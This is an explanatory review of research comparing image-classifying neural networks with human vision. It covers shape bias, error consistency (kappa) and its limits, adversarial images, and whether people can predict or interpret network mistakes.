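Comparisons between Imagen and CLIP can't isolate the effect of generative training, because the two models differ in almost everything else. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the design and data the same and varied only the training objective. They used a joint energy-based model, which is an ordinary classifier whose scores have a second use:

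p(y | x) = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_k)

p(x) = Σ exp(s_k) / Z

Here s_k is the network's score for class k on picture x, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1. The first formula is the usual one for a label's probability, and the second gives the probability of the picture itself. Suppose there are two classes, and one picture gets scores of 5 and 1 while another gets 2 and −2. The network gives the first class a probability of 98% for both pictures, because that probability depends only on the difference between the scores. But the sum of exponentials is about 20 times as large for the first picture, so the model assigns that picture about 20 times the probability.

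The training objective combines the two:

α · c · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y | x)

The factor c keeps the two parts comparable in strength. With α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and with α = 1 it learns only which pictures are probable. For the generative part, the network produces artificial pictures by changing existing ones in 20 small, noisy steps towards higher probability. Training then raises the probability of real pictures and lowers that of the artificial ones.

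Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks with α from 0 to 1 and compared them with people on six kinds of test. The best match was always at an intermediate α: 0.3 for agreement with the ClickMe maps of where people find evidence, 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and 0.5 to 0.6 for the others, including κ and judgements of how glossy a surface looks. Shape bias rose with α and reached almost 0.7 in the best mixed networks.

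In purely generative training (α = 1), the network is given no labels, so the part that chooses between classes keeps its random starting values. It was therefore bound to do badly on tests of classification, including κ and shape bias. The comparison with purely discriminative training is fairer for gloss, where the researchers fitted a separate simple classifier to the network's internal responses. Purely generative training still did worse on that test, and an equal mixture of the two did best.

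Adding generative training to an otherwise identical classifier raised both κ and shape bias, which suggests that the generative objective contributes something. But the effect was modest. The mixed networks still had a lower κ than both Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which had far more training data, and so also a lower κ than the blurred OpenCLIP.

The two findings may have a common cause. The researchers also used each network to alter cue-conflict images in small steps towards higher probability before classifying them. In networks with α of at least 0.3, these changes weakened the fine texture, kept the overall shape and increased shape bias. They made almost no difference in the purely discriminative network. Generative training might therefore work partly by teaching the network to filter out fine texture. To check this, one could blur the test pictures for all 11 networks and see whether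 the mixed ones lose their advantage.

### Asking for shape in words

On the same pictures, CLIP's shape bias was 0.80 with one phrase per category and 0.57 with 80 phrases per category. If wording matters that much, simply asking a model to use shape might work. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* with vision-language models, which connect an image network like CLIP's to a language model that can answer questions about pictures.

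They first measured shape bias with neutral instructions. In one test the models chose from the list of 16 categories, and in another the models wrote a short description, which a separate program assigned to a category. The average shape bias was 62% for the multiple-choice test and 64% for the descriptions, far above the standard ResNet-50's but far below people's.

Gavrikov and colleagues' direct comparison gives only weak support for their claim that these models favour shape more than image networks do on their own. They tested 11 models against the image networks built into them, and the full model had a higher shape bias in five cases and a lower one in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Most of the preference for shape therefore seems to come from the image network.

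Prompts alone could move shape bias down to 49% or up to 72% without much change in accuracy. The researchers wrote some prompts themselves, such as "Identify the primary shape in the image", and had a language model repeatedly write new ones, using the resulting shape bias and accuracy as feedback. Steering towards texture generally worked better than steering towards shape. People, by contrast, find it hard to ignore shape even when told to.

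A prompt can't add to what the image network extracts, so it probably changes only which of the available cues determines the answer. Prompting would then be similar to blurring, but weaker. The best prompt left shape bias 24 points below the human level, while blur raised it to the human level in OpenCLIP.

The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests of another conflict between cues, in which words and pictures disagree. Six models shown an object in an unusual colour reported the colour in the picture 64 to 79% of the time. Naming an object that has a typical colour lowered the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, the text and a picture of a ruler gave slightly different values for the same quantity. Given how accurately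 each model could read the two sources separately, the picture should have had a weight of 0.15 to 0.54 in its answer, but the actual weights were between 0.01 and 0.49. In such models, a mistake about a picture can therefore come from the wording of the question, and someone who looks only at the picture can't see that cause.

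## Whether more reliance on shape brings errors closer to people's

Several training methods raise a network's shape bias, some nearly to the human level. Researchers hope that a network that uses the same cues as people will also fail on the same pictures. Few studies have tested this directly, and the most direct test used cue-conflict images, which make its result hard to interpret.

### Shape-trained networks on cue-conflict images

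In an appendix to *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of networks trained on different amounts of repainted photographs. The appendix identifies the networks only by their shape bias, so the first column of the table is inferred from their other published scores.

| Probable training of the network | Shape bias | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of photograph, then ordinary ones only | 20.5% | 0.066 |
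| Ordinary photographs | 21.4% | 0.068 |
| Both kinds of photograph | 34.7% | 0.098 |
| Repainted photographs | 81.4% | 0.195 |

The κ between two people on the same pictures was 0.331. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks relying on shape make more human-like errors. The trend depends mostly on the last network. The other three networks' scores are probably too close to tell apart, based on simulations by Klein and colleagues.

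There is also a confound. On these pictures an answer counts as correct only if it names the shape, so a network that learns to name the shape more often comes closer to people's accuracy by definition, and this raises the cap on κ. Geirhos and colleagues don't calculate the cap, but the cap of about 0.12 for the standard ResNet-50 follows from their accuracy figures (77.5% for people and 18% for the network):

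expected agreement = 0.775 × 0.18 + 0.225 × 0.82 = 0.324

highest possible agreement = 1 − (0.775 − 0.18) = 0.405

highest possible κ = (0.405 − 0.324) / (1 − 0.324) = 0.12

ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 was therefore more than half its possible maximum. The maximum was higher for the network trained on repainted photographs. The appendix doesn't give that network's accuracy, but the network must have named the shape for at least 27% of the pictures to reach a κ of 0.195.

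A higher maximum doesn't raise κ by itself, since extra right answers that fell on random pictures would not bring a network closer to people. It helps to ask how many of a network's mistakes a typical person also makes. This follows from κ and the two accuracies, p1 and p2:

share of pictures both get wrong = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) + κ · (1 − expected) / 2

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is half of the agreement beyond chance, because the other half is pictures that both get right. The last column below is the result divided by the network's error rate.

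| Compared with a typical person | κ | Share of its errors that the person also makes |
|---|---|---|
| An observer with unrelated errors | 0 | 22.5% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 25% |
| Network with 81% shape bias | 0.195 | about 32% |
| Another person | 0.331 | 48% |

The 32% figure would stay between 31% and 33% if the missing accuracy were anywhere from 27% to 52.5%, the highest share of shapes that Doshi and colleagues found for any network. So the shape-trained network's errors were closer to people's on these pictures, but most of its errors were still on pictures that a typical person got right.

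The network's errors move closer to people's partly because it stops missing pictures that people find easy, so hard pictures make up a larger share of its remaining mistakes. This helps anyone who wants a network to fail where people expect it to, but it doesn't show that the network and people fail on the hard pictures for the same reason. Cue-conflict images also can't show whether reliance on shape matters apart from accuracy, because an answer on these images counts as correct only if it names the shape.

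### A measure that accuracy doesn't limit

The same problem affects the results for line drawings. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reanalysed the original answers and found that κ was low wherever two observers differed greatly in accuracy. They also derived a general limit that depends only on the difference in accuracy, d:

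κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

When accuracy differs by 0.6, κ can be at most 0.12, and when it differs by 0.2, κ can be at most 0.62. The researchers conclude that unequal accuracy at least partly explains the low κ between people and networks.

Qian and colleagues' reanalysis also casts doubt on the very high κ between networks, which unequal accuracy can't explain. They trace it to the step that turns a network's 1,000 probabilities into one of 16 answers. On line drawings, this step makes networks give a few of the answers far too often. Two networks that answer "bottle" to nearly everything will both be right about bottles and wrong about the rest, so their κ will be high even if they have little else in common. When Qian and colleagues replaced this step with a simple classifier fitted to the 16 categories, agreement between the networks was no longer unusually high.

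Their own measure avoids both problems by using an observer's internal responses instead of its answers. For a pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they find the direction in the responses that best separates the two. Each picture then has a position along that direction, with an obvious car far to one side and an ambiguous one near the middle. They do the same for a second observer and compute the correlation between the two sets of positions within each category. If both observers find the same cars obvious and the same cars ambiguous, the correlation is high, even if one makes many more mistakes.

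Qian and colleagues applied this to recordings from two macaque monkeys that looked at 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey, from two brain areas involved in recognising objects. The table gives the average correlations.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
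| 9 adversarially trained networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |

A gap therefore remains even when accuracy can't explain it. Among the 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones were less like the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). Adversarial training, which reliably raises shape bias, didn't narrow the gap. It made networks much more like one another (an average correlation of 0.69), so they seem to have converged on a common solution that differs from the monkeys'.

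This is only indirect evidence about people's mistakes. There were only two monkeys, they weren't classifying anything, and the objects may have meant less to them than to people. Adversarial training is also a poor stand-in for reliance on shape, since it can raise shape bias without making a network better at recognising shapes.

### Which categories get confused

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) looked at both which mistakes networks make and where they make them. They compared four vision transformers with a ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images. All five networks were trained on the full ImageNet collection as well as the usual 1,000 classes.

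They calculated κ and two measures based on confusion matrices. Each of these turns an observer's errors into a distribution and computes the Jensen–Shannon distance between a network's distribution and people's:

distance = √( [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)] / 2 )

Here p and q are the two distributions, m is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distance is zero if the distributions are identical.

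The class-wise distance compares how two observers' errors are spread across the true categories. If a person makes 6 errors on cats and 4 on dogs, and a network makes 60 on cats and 40 on dogs, the distance is zero, even though the network makes ten times as many errors. The inter-class distance also depends on which wrong answer each observer gives, so there are 240 possible kinds of error (16 true categories with 15 wrong answers each). If the person calls the cats dogs and the network calls them ovens, only the inter-class distance increases.

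The transformers had a higher shape bias than the ResNet. They also had a higher κ with people and a smaller class-wise distance. However, the ResNet was closer to people in inter-class distance. Tuli and colleagues attribute this to shape bias excluding answers that match neither cue, which make up most of the errors.

That explanation is plausible, but the inter-class result may also have a statistical cause. A network that misses 80% of the 1,280 pictures makes about 1,000 errors, or about four for each of the 240 kinds of error. With counts this small, chance variation makes two distributions look further apart than they are, and the fewer errors a network makes, the worse the problem is. The transformers probably made fewer errors here, which would put them at a disadvantage. The design of the picture set may also favour the ResNet. Every pairing of a shape with a different texture appears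 in the same number of pictures, so a network that always followed texture would spread its errors evenly over all 240 kinds. If people's errors on these pictures are also widely scattered, the network's errors would resemble theirs only because of how the set was designed.

#### Fine-tuning for shape

Tuli and colleagues then tested whether raising a network's shape bias changes its errors. They trained the ResNet and the smallest transformer further on ImageNet photographs altered by rotation, blanked-out rectangles, edge filtering, blur, colour distortion and noise. Several of these alterations had raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

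Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's. Its κ fell and its inter-class distance grew, both by statistically significant amounts, and its class-wise distance showed a weaker upward trend. The transformer's errors became slightly more like people's, but the change was not statistically significant.

The ResNet's result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a higher shape bias brings more human-like errors. It is especially striking because the test used cue-conflict images, where naming more shapes should raise the maximum possible κ. The fine-tuned ResNet may have given fewer texture answers but no more shape answers, which would raise its shape bias without making it more accurate. Similarly, the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues retrained with noise had a lower κ than the standard version when its shape bias reached 0.78.

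The experiment tested only one network of each type, so it can't show how common this is. But it shows that an increase in shape bias isn't enough to predict an increase in κ.

### Five image sets and twelve

Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks made errors more like people's on only five of the 2021 benchmark's 17 image sets: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs.

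The split between these five sets and the other twelve seems to mostly fit the idea that having to use shape makes errors human-like, but one set is an exception. Among the five, sketches, line drawings and silhouettes contain little besides shape, the cue-conflict test rewards using it, and blur removes fine texture. Most of the other twelve consist of photographs with a general distortion, such as noise, low contrast, false colours, rotation or warping. The exception is one of the twelve, which contains photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Repainting also makes texture useless as a cue, so this set should belong with the five if having to use shape makes errors human-like.

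The more consistent difference between the two groups is that people are more accurate on the five sets and the best networks are more accurate on the twelve. Unequal accuracy therefore probably explains part of the split. Klein and colleagues point out that many of the benchmark's comparisons pair a person with a network of very different accuracy, while pairs of people usually have similar accuracy. The 2020 study's small test on ordinary photographs is consistent with this, because networks were already about as accurate as people there, and the more accurate networks had a lower κ.

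Unequal accuracy can't fully explain the results on the five sets, because κ can have room to rise without rising. As networks got better at these pictures, they must have improved mostly on the ones people also get right. The benchmark can't show whether they did this by using shape as people do, or whether some sketches are clearer to any observer.

Training on blurred pictures has done little to make errors more human-like, though it should help if fine detail is the main obstacle. Wolff and colleagues report that the blur-trained networks of Jang and Tong had a slightly higher κ than standard networks but stayed well below 0.2. OpenCLIP reached a κ of 0.37 when Wolff and colleagues blurred only its test pictures.

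### Classifiers that are better than people

Wolff and colleagues also worked out how high κ could go at each level of accuracy on this benchmark. They rewrote the formula for κ as

κ = 2(r − p·q) / (p + q − 2·p·q)

where p is the classifier's accuracy, q is a person's, and r is the share of pictures that both get right. Once p is fixed, only r can change, and a higher r always means a higher κ. The best strategy for a classifier that may get, say, 100 pictures right is therefore to get right the ones that people tend to get right.

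To find those pictures, the researchers gave every picture a score that rises with the number of participants who classified it correctly. They marked the highest-scoring pictures as right and the rest as wrong, tried every possible number of right answers, and recorded the best κ for each. They did this for each of the benchmark's 46 conditions, then combined the results into a single curve, the accuracy-consistency frontier, which no classifier can exceed.

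The curve peaks at a κ of 0.674, where accuracy is 67%, slightly below the human average of 72%. κ then falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. Real networks show signs of the same pattern. As the researchers increasingly blurred the test pictures, OpenCLIP networks tended to reach their highest κ when their accuracy was about the same as people's.

A low κ is therefore ambiguous for a classifier that is more accurate than people. Suppose a person misclassifies 30 out of 100 pictures, and a network misclassifies only pictures that the person also got wrong.

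| Network's mistakes, all shared with the person | κ |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 |

The person also makes all five of the network's mistakes, which is close to ideal for a user. Yet the network's κ is close to that of a standard ResNet-50 on the benchmark. For such a network, it would be more informative to report the share of its mistakes that people also make, which is 100% here, alongside the 30% expected by chance.

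Differences in accuracy don't explain every low κ, though. Noisy Student, the most accurate network in the 2021 benchmark, averaged 83% accuracy. Based on average accuracies alone, its κ with people could have been as high as about 0.69, but it was 0.17. The true maximum is lower because the accuracy gap is larger in some conditions than the averages suggest. Still, the shortfall is large enough that the network probably also fails on pictures people find easy.

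#### Whether better means different

Wolff and colleagues believe that the trade-off is more than arithmetic. They think a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people don't, so its behaviour should generally differ from theirs. But a network could also be more accurate by using the same features more reliably. The benchmark's participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and some of their errors were lapses or misplaced clicks.

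*LAION-C* gave people more time to look, showing photographs to 19 people for 2.5 seconds each. The photographs were distorted in six ways that are rare even in huge collections of web images. For example, the mosaic distortion replaces the tiles of a picture with small photographs of matching colour, and the sticker distortion covers most of the object with scraps of other photographs. The best of the 58 networks got 67.5% of the pictures right, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best person.

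The paper gives the range of κ between networks and people as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. Both ranges are similar to that for older networks in the 2021 benchmark, and the researchers conclude that newer networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

The comparison between the two benchmarks is only rough. Only one person saw each picture in *LAION-C*, so there is no κ between people to compare with. The 2021 benchmark calculates κ separately for each strength of distortion. If the newer study mixed weak and strong distortions, its κ would be higher, because both people and networks do well on weak ones and badly on strong ones.

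Unequal accuracy also matters much more for some distortions than for others. In one, a checkerboard pattern makes parts of the picture much lighter or darker. The best network overall got 97% of these pictures right and people got 53%, so by the formula above its κ couldn't exceed about 0.06. On the mosaics the two were almost equally accurate, at 49% and 51%, so a low κ there would be good evidence that they fail for different reasons.

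The sticker results give some support to Wolff and colleagues' view. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. Across all strengths, the best network got 53% of the sticker pictures right, and people got 29%. The researchers suspect that networks succeed by using the background that remains visible. They didn't test this, but it is hard to see how a network could do so well from the shape of an object that is almost entirely covered.

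## Whether people can explain or predict the mistakes

In the cue-conflict test by Geirhos and colleagues, networks with a higher shape bias also had a higher κ. But κ doesn't measure whether people understand a mistake, and finding that out requires showing people the mistakes.

In most experiments, researchers tell people that a machine gave a strange answer, then ask them to pick that answer from a list. This task falls between explaining a mistake, where people already know the network's answer, and predicting one. Seeing the answer on the list is a big hint, and people don't have to judge whether the network would fail.

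### Guessing the network's label from a list

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments of this kind with 1,800 people online. They told most participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess its answer. Five experiments used fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as an object. AlexNet, for example, labelled a round golden blob "bagel".

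The original paper gives the average agreement between people and the network only for the first experiment. The other averages in the table come from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Pictures | Choices | Average agreement | Chance | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that fool AlexNet | Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% | 98% |
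| Same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | 91% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures for each label | 29% | 12.5% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 16% | 11% | 89% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Network's label or a random one | 73% | 50% | 87% |
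| 3D objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 60% | 50% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the last column, which makes agreement look nearly universal. But in the experiments with 48 labels, people counted as above chance if they had two or more matches in 48 pictures, and so did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance under this rule. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the network on half of the pictures. Still, 10% agreement is about five times the chance rate, so the patterns gave people some information about the network's answer.

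Dujmović and colleagues suspected that this information was mostly superficial, such as a colour or a curve that ruled out some of the labels. They tested this by offering people four labels for each of ten patterns. The network had misclassified one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. Some participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while others chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could fit an orange curve. Across the ten patterns, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives but only 28.5% with similar ones, where guessing would give 25%.

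People's accuracy also depended on which pictures they saw. For each of ten classes, the researchers had five patterns that fooled the network equally well. People did far better than chance on the pattern that looked most like its class, and worse than chance on the one that looked least like it. When the researchers made their own static-like images, people did no better than chance at matching any of them to its label. Patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier. Given similar alternatives, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

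This test was deliberately hard, because the researchers picked similar alternatives by eye to suit the picture. The two sets of results are compatible if explaining a mistake is treated as different from predicting it. Someone who hears that the network answered "volcano" can point to the orange curve as a plausible explanation, but could not have predicted that answer, because the curve fits a lighter about as well. The explanation may also be wrong, since the network chose "volcano" from 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence and so probably used something besides the curve.

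In one of the two experiments with 48 labels, participants tried to think like the machine, and in the other they said what the picture looked like to them. The average agreement was the same in both, which suggests that people had no separate idea of how the machine works, or at least none that helped them guess.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the network's answer when an attacker makes tiny changes to every pixel, as in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". They suggest that human eyes are too weak to detect such changes. Dujmović and colleagues reply that weak eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or pose, and people see those changes clearly but ignore them.

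### Ordinary photographs and heatmaps

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether people could identify a network's mistakes on ordinary, unaltered ImageNet photographs. They showed online workers a misclassified photograph with its correct label, told them that an algorithm had taken it for something else, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five labels. The other four were random ImageNet labels, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

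Some workers also saw five heatmaps, which mark the parts of the picture that mattered most to the network. The heatmaps hindered workers, although the researchers had expected them to help. The table shows how often workers picked the network's answer. The last four rows group the second experiment's photographs by the apparent cause of the mistake, leaving out six whose ImageNet label was probably wrong.

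| Photographs | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 81% | 73% |
| Second experiment | 73% | 63% |
| Object looks like another class (112) | 84% | 66% |
| Network went by part of the object (44) | 52% | 57% |
| Network named another object in the picture (20) | 71% | 74% |
| Network went by the background (18) | 59% | 41% |

The second experiment is better controlled, since both groups saw the same photographs and nobody was in both groups. Shen and Huang suggest that the heatmaps may be inaccurate, hard to read, or unreliable when the network is wrong. A heatmap also shows only which parts of the image the network relied on, which may not help people when the whole object looks like something else.

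Workers succeeded 73% of the time without help, but the test was easy. They knew that the network had failed, and random labels are seldom plausible. If a network confuses two breeds of terrier, the answer is probably the only dog on the list. In more than half of the photographs in the second experiment, the network had confused things that look alike.

The breakdown by cause offers some support for the hope that shape training makes mistakes easier to understand. Workers had the most trouble with mistakes based on part of an object, such as a restaurant's dome that the network may have taken for the canopy of a rickshaw. A network that used the arrangement of the whole object should make fewer of these, and its remaining mistakes would be easier to guess. In the first experiment, however, workers guessed 76% of the part-based mistakes, not far below the 81% they guessed overall. Shen and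 Huang also assigned the causes by inspecting the pictures, so the categories are human explanations that nobody checked against the network.

Heatmaps do better in some other studies. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 1,150 people and found that their usefulness varied widely across three practical tasks. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that heatmaps and example pictures each helped people catch an AI's errors. This result may differ from Shen and Huang's because noticing that an answer is probably wrong is a different task from naming the wrong answer.

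Folke and colleagues had also found earlier that people tend to assume an AI makes decisions the way they do. This fits the 48-label experiments, in which asking people to think like a machine gave the same result as asking them to name the picture. If people predict a network's answers from how a picture looks to them, a network that uses human-like features should be easier to predict. But they would also expect a correct answer whenever a picture looks easy to them, so failures on easy pictures would still surprise them.

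### Changes that also sway people

Adversarial training is another way to make mistakes understandable. It makes a network rely less on patterns that a small change can reverse. An attacker who wants to change such a network's answer from "dog" to "cat" therefore gains little by altering thousands of faint patterns, and has to alter the higher-contrast features that the network still uses. The most efficient way to do this may be to draw something like a cat's eyes and ears onto the dog. With an ordinary network, altering faint patterns is enough, and the picture looks the same as before or slightly noisy.

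The training objective doesn't guarantee that people use the surviving features. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) mention one possible reason these changes affect people, which is that people and networks use overlapping spatial frequencies. But the frequency band that ordinary networks use also includes the human one, so overlap alone can't explain why adversarial training makes such a difference.

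Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured that difference. They used several versions of ResNet-50 to compute changes to photographs of nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine names. The largest changes in the main comparisons had a length of 30. On the same scale, the strongest adversarially trained network in the model-vs-human benchmark was trained with a length of 5. A change of length 30, spread evenly over a picture, alters each colour value by about 20 of its 255 levels, which is clearly visible. But random changes of that size don't affect what people see in a picture, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a length of about 130.

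When researchers used an adversarially trained network to compute changes meant only to make that network wrong, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the researchers aimed the changes at a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same size limit, had no effect.

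The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so these were not just errors made at a glance. By contrast, Bartoldson and colleagues report that changes computed with ordinary networks fool people only when the picture appears briefly. But people typically needed a change about twice as large as the one that fooled the trained network. For changes between those two sizes, the network gives a new answer while people still see the original animal.

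*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), which came out a few months before Gaziv and colleagues' study, takes the opposite view of human vision. It calls it a myth that people suffer from adversarial examples, and argues that the pictures that mislead people are merely hard, ambiguous or illusory. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a changed photograph of a dog now looks like a cat to most people, one can say that the change fooled them, or that the picture is now ambiguous, so "dog" is no longer clearly right. Either way, people can easily understand why the network answered "cat".

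#### What the most robust networks still get wrong

If networks became robust enough, attacks might succeed only by also changing what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for signs of this in a network that got 73.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under attack, the best result at the time. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 pictures the network got wrong.

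The researchers judged 727 of these pictures, or 28%, to be invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the object, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. That is about 280 pictures, or 11% of the network's failures.

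The three people still got about 64% of the 2,629 pictures right, so even this network didn't fail mainly on pictures that people misread. The 64% follows from the paper's estimate of 90.46% human accuracy on all the attacked pictures, which assumes that people would get every picture right that the network got right. The raters were also a small and unusual sample, since all three worked on the study. But each of them did much worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the attacks clearly affected what they saw.

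Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that adversarial training will level off at about 90% accuracy under attack, however much computing it uses. That is close to their estimate for people, which suggests that the remaining failures could be mostly on invalid pictures. But they estimate that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they consider impractical. Attacks on a more robust network would also produce different pictures, which people might classify more or less accurately.

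None of this shows that relying on shape makes mistakes easier to understand, since adversarial training can raise shape bias without making a network better at recognising shapes. Training on repainted photographs also raises shape bias but barely makes networks more robust to attacks, so changes that people can't see presumably still fool those networks.

### Readable features inside the network

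People could also try to explain a mistake by looking inside the network. For example, if a network calls a picture of a clock "bicycle", the mistake makes sense if a unit (one of the many feature detectors in a layer) that responds to wheels also responded strongly to the picture. This works only if people can tell what the units respond to, which might be easier in networks that behave more like people, because such networks may use features that people recognise.

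*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this expectation on nine networks. For each of 767 units, participants saw nine pictures that the unit responds to strongly and nine that it responds to weakly. They then predicted which of two new pictures would get the stronger response. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

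When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better with networks that were more accurate or ranked higher on the model-vs-human benchmark. When the examples were artificial pictures, computed to excite a unit as much as possible, people did better with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the ordinary ResNet-50. Photographs were still more helpful for both networks.

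The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The new pictures produced the most extreme responses in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme ones for two of the networks, people did much worse, and with artificial examples they barely beat chance. A picture that a network misclassifies doesn't necessarily produce extreme responses, so this kind of understanding may not help people explain or predict mistakes.

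#### Two tests without a process of elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a further flaw in that experiment. The researchers repeated it for two of the networks but replaced the strongly exciting pictures with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer. People could evidently rule out one of the new pictures because it resembled the weakly exciting examples. Relative to these baselines, the transformer's units were easier to understand than ResNet-50's, even though the transformer originally scored lower (80% against 83%).

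The researchers designed two new tests that don't allow this. They also replaced single units, which often respond to several unrelated things, with features from a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to rewrite a network's responses as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature should stand for one thing. They tested features that mattered most to each network's answers on 559 pictures. Participants saw nine pictures that activate a feature, heatmaps of where it responds in them, and an artificial picture.

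In one test, participants clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to respond. The score for a click depends on p, the share of the picture where the response is weaker than at the click, and m, the same share for a point with an average response. For clicks above the average it is

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m)

If an average response is stronger than the response in 70% of the picture, and the response at the click is stronger than in 85% of it, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click where the response is weaker than average gets a score between 0 and 0.5.

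In the other test, participants described the feature in a few words. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fit the parts of the pictures that activate the feature, and a language program to measure how similar the descriptions were to one another. The table gives the results, with the click scores multiplied by 100. An unrelated description would score about 0.19 for fit.

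| Network | Click score | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller), trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

Every network with newer, large-scale training had less readable features than the ViT of the same size trained on labels. SigLIP and DINOv2 had the least readable features in the table, yet networks of these two types did far better than an ordinary ViT on the visual anagrams, which test the use of global shape. This fits poorly with the idea that shape makes networks understandable, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same versions of the networks.

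A possible reason is that the readable features were local. Across the six networks, the more a network's features responded to small areas, the better people did on both tests. A feature that represents the arrangement of a whole animal has to respond to a large area, and people may find it hard to point to or describe. If so, training a network to use global shape could make its features harder to read, even if its answers become more human-like.

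Readability correlated with grouping very different things as people do, for example treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. This might be a reason to train networks on odd-one-out judgements. Readability didn't correlate with classification accuracy or with focusing on the same parts of a picture as people do. With six networks and 27 correlations, some of these patterns could easily be due to chance.

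Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although they did badly on those features. Asking people whether a network's behaviour makes sense to them is therefore not a good test of whether they understand it.

### The missing experiment

No study seems to have compared how well people predict the errors of a shape-trained network and an ordinary one, though the necessary methods exist. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture correctly. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) asked both when and how machines would misclassify natural photographs. An experiment on shape would need to ask people to predict when and how networks would err, using networks that differ mainly in how they use shape.

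The networks should have the same design, and their training should use the same original photographs. One would have ordinary training, and the others would learn to use shape by different methods, such as the simulated infancy or repainted photographs. Shape bias isn't enough to confirm that the training worked, so the researchers should also report how many shapes each network identifies and how well it does on the anagrams.

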